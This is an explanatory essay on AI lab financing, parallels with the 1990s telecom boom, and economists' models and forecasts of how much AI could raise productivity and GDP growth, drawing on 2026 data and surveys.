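Several companies that sell computing power to Anthropic also own part of it. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports that Amazon has invested $13 billion since 2023 and agreed to lend or otherwise provide up to $15 billion more as Anthropic reaches certain levels of computing capacity. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, agreed to buy $26 billion of shares alongside the stock market listing, according to Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani*.

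Critics call it circular financing when a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab and the lab spends the money on that company's chips. The chip maker then reports $10 billion in sales, and its share price may rise even though no outside customer has paid for anything. The International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than expected: share prices would fall, borrowers would struggle to repay their debts, and the promised revenue would not materialize.

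This money mainly inflates the suppliers' sales. Anthropic's revenue comes from people and firms that use Claude, and investments don't count toward it, although some investors are also customers. Amazon's $28 billion in investment and financing would cover only about a quarter of what Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon. The rest has to come from sales or other investors.

Anthropic is less dependent on such money than the critics suggest. In the first nine months of 2026, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. The criticism fits OpenAI better, since its sales cover less than half of its costs. Both labs could still suffer if their suppliers' interests changed. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, Anthropic warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its investors, suppliers, distributors and competitors all at once, and that their incentives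 may not match its own.

### The telecom boom of the late 1990s

Telecom companies made similar commitments in the late 1990s. They borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable, partly because of a popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Traffic was actually doubling about once a year. Meanwhile, new equipment let each fiber carry far more data, so capacity grew much faster than traffic and prices collapsed. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the biggest network owners, went bankrupt in 2002. Internet use kept growing, and later businesses such as online video benefited from the cheap capacity.

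Nordhaus's estimate helps explain why investors lost so much. Shares in computer, software, telecom and similar companies gained about $6 trillion in value between 1995 and 2000. Nordhaus calculated that this gain would have been reasonable if the companies could keep 90% of the benefits of their faster productivity growth. If they kept only the share that innovators had kept in the past, the gain should have been about $400 billion, one-fifteenth as much. Investors could therefore greatly overpay for these companies even if they were right that the technology would change the economy.

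Much of the fiber laid during the telecom boom went unused for years, whereas in the AI boom Anthropic had to buy extra computing at high prices in 2026 because it didn't have enough. This shortage could quickly become a surplus if the capacity the labs have ordered arrives just as their sales level off, as OpenAI's did in October and November.

If a lab failed, its suppliers would probably rent its data centers to someone else at a discount. Companies could use them to run open models, which would still be available if any lab failed. Companies might then use more AI than before while the industry's revenue fell. But the benefit might not last as long as it did with fiber, which stays useful for decades. Data centers last 15 to 20 years, but the chips inside them can become uncompetitive within a few years as newer ones come out, and someone would then have to pay to replace them.

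## Whether AI spending raises economic growth

If customers moved to cheap open models, AI could add to output while the labs' revenue fell. AI's effect on growth depends on how much work it saves, how much of the economy that work makes up, and what people do with the time saved. Economists' estimates range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to growth of 30% a year or more.

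### The rule behind modest estimates

Most low estimates use a rule called Hulten's theorem, after the economist Charles Hulten. If a technology makes part of the economy cheaper to run, productivity in the whole economy rises by roughly that part's share of GDP times the saving:

productivity gain ≈ share of GDP affected × average cost saving

If AI cut the cost of legal work by 30% and legal work made up 1% of GDP, productivity would rise by 0.3%.

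Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used this rule for an estimate that first circulated in 2024. It has four inputs:

1. AI can help with 19.9% of the work in the US economy.
2. Firms will find AI profitable for only 23% of that work within ten years.
3. AI saves 27% of the labor cost, based on early studies of call center workers and writing tasks.
4. Labor makes up 57% of the cost of the work.

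19.9% × 23% × 27% × 57% ≈ 0.7%

That is 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. GDP would grow slightly more because firms would also invest more, but by less than 2% over the decade.

Newer measurements of the third input hardly change the result. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI raises productivity by 15% to 30% in most workplace experiments and by 20% to 60% in controlled studies. The next table varies the inputs and treats each productivity gain as a cost saving of the same percentage, which makes the results slightly too high.

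| Work for which firms use AI | Labor cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 27% (Acemoglu) | 0.7% |
| 4.6% | 15% | 0.4% |
| 4.6% | 30% | 0.8% |
| 19.9% (everything AI can help with) | 30% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 30% | 8.6% |

The share of work for which firms can profitably use AI matters much more. Acemoglu's 23% came from research on computer vision, and AI has become much cheaper since 2024, so the share is probably larger than Acemoglu assumed.

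*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reran the formula and got a gain of 19.9% over ten years. It left out Acemoglu's 23% and replaced the 27% cost saving with a projected productivity gain of 175%, but a cost saving can't exceed 100%. Workers who produce 175% more per hour need 64% less time for each task. Using 64% as the saving reduces the ten-year gain to 7.2%, and restoring the 23% reduces it to 1.7%.

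Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* applied Hulten's theorem to 100,000 conversations with Claude. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken a person about 90 minutes without AI and that AI cut this by about 80%. If the whole US economy adopted the AI of late 2025 over ten years, output per hour would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year and total factor productivity by an extra 1.1 points, the latter about 15 times Acemoglu's estimate.

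These estimates of time savings are probably too high, because they leave out the time people spent checking and correcting Claude's work after the chat. Randomized trials have typically found savings of 14% to 56%, and in some cases AI made people slower. In January 2026, Anthropic repeated the calculation with a million conversations and discounted tasks at which Claude often failed. The estimated extra growth in output per hour fell from 1.8 percentage points to 1.2 for conversations in the Claude app and 1.0 for businesses' automated use.

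The cutoff for counting tasks mattered even more. Anthropic counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in the million conversations, and chose that cutoff because it reproduced the earlier result. Counting every task that appeared at least 15 times would have raised the estimate to about 5 points a year. Anthropic's estimate of 1.8 points therefore depends heavily on how many rare uses of AI one expects to become common.

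### Why the remaining tasks hold back the rest

Hulten's theorem works best for small changes. If AI makes some tasks almost free, the tasks it can't do, which the Stanford economist Charles Jones calls weak links, start to limit output. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that can invert matrices very quickly but needs a person to decide which matrix to invert.

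The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. For example, a hospital with unlimited free X-ray readings still needs surgeons.

Suppose tasks that account for a share s of spending become free and unlimited. If the people and machines that used to do them all move to the remaining tasks, output rises once by a factor of:

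(1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

With s = 0.3 and σ = 0.5, this is 0.7^(−2), or about 2.04, so output roughly doubles. If nobody moves to other work, the exponent is −σ/(1 − σ) and output rises only 1.43-fold. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti 2026) uses the formula without movement in its examples of free software and free office work. The table adds the results when workers do move.

| What becomes free | Share of GDP | σ | Gain if nobody moves | Gain if everyone moves |
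|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.5 | 2% | 4% |
| An invented example | 30% | 0.5 | 43% | 104% |
| Office and professional work | 33% | 0.3 | 19% | 78% |

A 19% gain is surprisingly small for making a third of the economy free, but the figure assumes that displaced office workers produce nothing else. The gain would probably start near 19% and rise as they found other jobs. It would be unlikely to reach 78%, because many office workers would be less suited to the remaining jobs, as an accountant might be to electrical work.

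These are one-time gains, but they could raise growth for a long time. If they doubled output over twenty years, growth would be about 3.6 points higher each year, then return to the pace at which the remaining tasks improve.

Weak links also matter for the labs' revenue. When σ is below 1, the economy spends a smaller share of its income on a task as that task gets cheaper. Computing power has improved about 100 million-fold since the early 1970s (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026), yet software is only about 2% of the US economy. So for AI revenue to keep growing much faster than the economy, AI has to take on new kinds of work as well as get cheaper.

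In a study of weak links in American economic history, Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened, even if existing machines had kept improving. This suggests that most of the gain comes from using machines for more tasks. The estimate relies on ChatGPT to determine when each task became automated, which they call a "heroic measurement".

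They then simulated two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. The faster simulation starts with 4.2% growth in 2020, about twice the normal rate, so its dates are probably too early even if its logic is right.

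Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that this model leaves out much of what is new about AI. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, but real companies would have a strong incentive to work on the bottlenecks. The model also leaves out AI that specifically improves AI, and digital workers whose numbers can grow much faster than the human population. These objections are fair, although Coey admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a better model.

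### What explosive-growth models add

In models of explosive growth, AI and robots also do physical work and research, so few weak links remain. At present, adding machines without adding people brings smaller and smaller gains, because each new machine has fewer people to run it. If machines could do all the work, doubling their number would double output, and factories could build new workers. Growth would then be:

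growth rate = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out

Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20% of its output, produces 40 cents a year per dollar of machines and loses 5% of its machines to wear. With those figures, a fully automated economy would grow by only 3% a year:

20% × 0.40 − 5% = 3%

For 30% growth, each dollar of machines would have to produce $1.75 a year, more than four times as much. If the economy invested half its output, 70 cents would be enough. Replacing human workers therefore doesn't produce explosive growth by itself. The machines also have to become much more productive, or people have to invest far more.

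Automated research could make machines more productive, which would raise output and fund more research. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of this loop with one number. If it is above 1, growth in their model accelerates until output becomes infinite, at which point the model no longer describes a real economy. They estimate the number at 0.95 based on American business as a whole and 2.06 based on the computer industry. At 2.06, output becomes infinite after 23 years in a simple version of the model, but after about 40 years when the model includes weak links, which are essential tasks where productivity improves slowly.

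The narrower loop in which AI improves AI needs no factories, so it could start before robots are ready. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that the loop would still need computing power for experiments and data for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a growing economy could pay for more of both. But AI that became very good at designing AI would raise GDP only modestly until it could also do a large share of other work.

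Much of the disagreement is about whether some essential tasks will always need people. Jones and Tonetti suggest running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night as possible examples. If 5% of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

But the economy could become much larger first. With σ = 0.3, making the other 95% free would raise output 3.6-fold if nobody moved to the remaining work and 72-fold if everyone did. A 72-fold increase over thirty years would require growth of about 15% a year. So even if permanent weak links prevent growth from accelerating forever, it could stay far above anything on record for decades.

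Forecasts from such models still differ widely. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario the piece attributes to Jones. The economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labor. GATE, a model that combines AI development with the wider economy, produced surges in growth more easily than its makers had expected, according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025).

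### What economists expect

The most detailed survey of expert opinion comes from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They asked for forecasts of the US economy and for the chance of each of three scenarios for AI in 2030:

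- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all five-day freelance programming jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

On average, economists gave these a 39%, 47% and 14% chance. The median forecasts for annual GDP growth, averaged over the five years before each date, were:

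| Group | 2030, overall | 2050, overall | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The typical economist therefore expects growth about half a percentage point above the usual official forecasts of around 2%. But economists were very uncertain. Assuming rapid AI progress, they typically gave an 80% chance that growth in 2050 would be between 1% and 7%. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

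Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave several reasons for expecting modest growth even with rapid AI progress, according to the institute's summary. Firms would take time to adopt AI, power plants and data centers would take years to build, and an aging population and trade wars would slow the economy. The economists also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, which would offset some of the gains.

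Critics of the weak-links view would find annual growth of 3.5% too low for this scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute calculates that growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% would make the economy 25% larger by 2050. With σ = 0.5, the weak-links formula gives the same gain if only 11% of spending becomes free and all the displaced workers find other work, or if 20% becomes free and none of them do. In the scenario, AI and robots can do most tasks as cheaply and reliably as people by 2030, and would then have twenty years to get cheaper. One reader of the summary also argued that robots could remove the need for buildings, shifts and layers of management designed around human workers, which a calculation based on existing jobs would leave out.

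The scenarios describe what AI can do, but laws or customs could keep firms from using it. Those obstacles could explain a figure as low as 3.5% only if they lasted for decades while firms gave up very large savings.

The economists who responded may not represent the profession. Only two came from the survey's list of well-known economists, and respondents were younger and more often European than the people invited, although Karger and colleagues adjusted for experience and region. The answers also predate most of 2026's progress. By November, public models could complete about half of METR's software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That exceeds the programming part of the slow scenario for 2030, but robots have much further to go.

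### The US economy in 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the revised official estimate that Axios reported in November. That is well above the survey's 2.5%, but a single quarter is a poor guide. Growth was only 1.4% in the last quarter of 2025, partly because of a government shutdown.

Output per hour is a better test of whether AI makes workers more productive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that in businesses outside farming, it was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. This matches the average since 1947 and is slightly above the 1.8% average since 2019. Over roughly the same year, the labs' revenue rose several-fold.

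Workers' reports suggest that AI contributed a small part of this growth. In the Real-Time Population Survey, the share of work hours that generative AI saved rose from 1.7% to 2.1% in about a year. If workers used all the extra time to produce more, AI would have raised output per hour by about 0.4%, or a fifth of the actual increase. AI's contribution could be smaller if people took some of the time as breaks, or larger if AI agents did useful work that employees didn't count.

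*AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article published in The Nightly, called the evidence for large AI gains thin. Some people had already taken slow hiring in 2025 as a sign that an AI productivity boom had begun, because the economy grew by 2.2% while employers added only about 15,000 jobs a month. But output has grown at least two points faster than employment in nearly a third of the years since 1950.

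AI spending has clearly raised GDP more directly, through data center construction, which counts toward GDP whether or not anyone later finds the AI useful. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025, although it was only about 4% of GDP. The true contribution was smaller because many chips came from abroad, and statisticians subtract imports when calculating GDP. The build-out continued to support business investment in the third quarter of 2026.

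This source of growth lasts only as long as investment keeps rising. If companies increase their yearly spending on American-made equipment from $400 billion to $500 billion, GDP rises by $100 billion that year. If they spend $500 billion again the next year, that spending adds nothing to growth, and if they cut back to $400 billion, growth falls. For data centers to raise growth permanently, the AI they run has to make the rest of the economy more productive.

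Studies of young workers offer mixed evidence that AI is already replacing people:

- **United States.** In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Their August 2026 update put the gap with less exposed workers of the same age at 19%.
- **Denmark.** Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline, but it had little connection with whether a worker's employer had adopted AI.
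- **France.** The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no clear fall in total employment.
- **Canada.** Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

The Danish and Canadian results suggest that something other than AI, such as a general slowdown in hiring, explains at least part of the decline. Karger and colleagues also cite Davis's finding that wages in the American industries most exposed to AI have not fallen, although employment there has grown more slowly than elsewhere. AI may well be reducing entry-level hiring in some occupations, but so far any effect is too small or too recent to change the national productivity figures much.

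### Computers and the productivity J-curve

Computers also spread for years before they had a visible effect on productivity. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Growth in output per hour picked up in the mid-1990s, then slowed again about ten years later. The first three rows below are approximate official averages for American business.

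| Period | Yearly growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1974–1994 | 1.5% |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% |
| 2005–2015 | 1.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Some of the revival came from the computer industry, which made much better machines at lower prices. The rest came from businesses that used them, such as retailers that reorganized their warehouses and deliveries. An extra 1.3 points a year for ten years left output per hour about 14% higher than it would otherwise have been. Total factor productivity growth rose by about 0.6 points in the late 1990s, according to research cited by the Forecasting Research Institute.

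Anthropic's estimates of 1.0 to 1.8 extra percentage points a year would therefore be similar in size to the productivity revival that computers brought. That would be a large benefit, but the 1.1-point gain in total factor productivity would probably still leave growth below the 3% that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal set as the minimum for transformative AI.

IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, and the revival in productivity growth began about 14 years later. The same delay after ChatGPT's release would put an AI revival around 2036. Early adoption of AI was three times as fast as that of personal computers, and if its effects on productivity also came three times as fast, they would show up in 2027. A single precedent can't reliably predict either date, but ordinary productivity growth four years after ChatGPT's release doesn't rule out a later surge.

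The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained part of the delay with the "productivity J-curve". A firm that adopts a new technology has to train its staff, redesign jobs and reorganize its records. This work is an investment, but statisticians mostly don't count it as output, so measured productivity dips at first and rises later, in the shape of a J.

A hypothetical company has 100 employees who produce $10 million of goods a year. It assigns ten of them to prepare the business for AI.

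| Stage | Employees making goods | Employees reorganizing | Measured output | Output per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 0 | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Preparation | 90 | 10 | $9 million | $90,000 |
| Afterward | 100 | 0 | $12 million | $120,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 33%, for a lasting gain of 20%. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting such investments in computer hardware and software would have put US productivity in 2017 almost 16% above the official level.

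American firms are probably making similar investments in AI now, but these could hide only a limited amount of growth. To hide an extra two points of productivity growth in one year, firms would have to move another 2% of all work hours from ordinary production to uncounted preparation. Workers used generative AI for only 5.3% of their hours in August 2026, including time spent using it for ordinary tasks. Preparation for AI could plausibly be hiding a few tenths of a point of growth, but it is unlikely to be hiding several points a year.

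The J-curve also implies that measured productivity should eventually grow unusually fast, as firms finish reorganizing and start to benefit. If AI use keeps spreading but output per hour is still growing at about 2% a year in the early 2030s, delayed benefits will be a much less convincing explanation.
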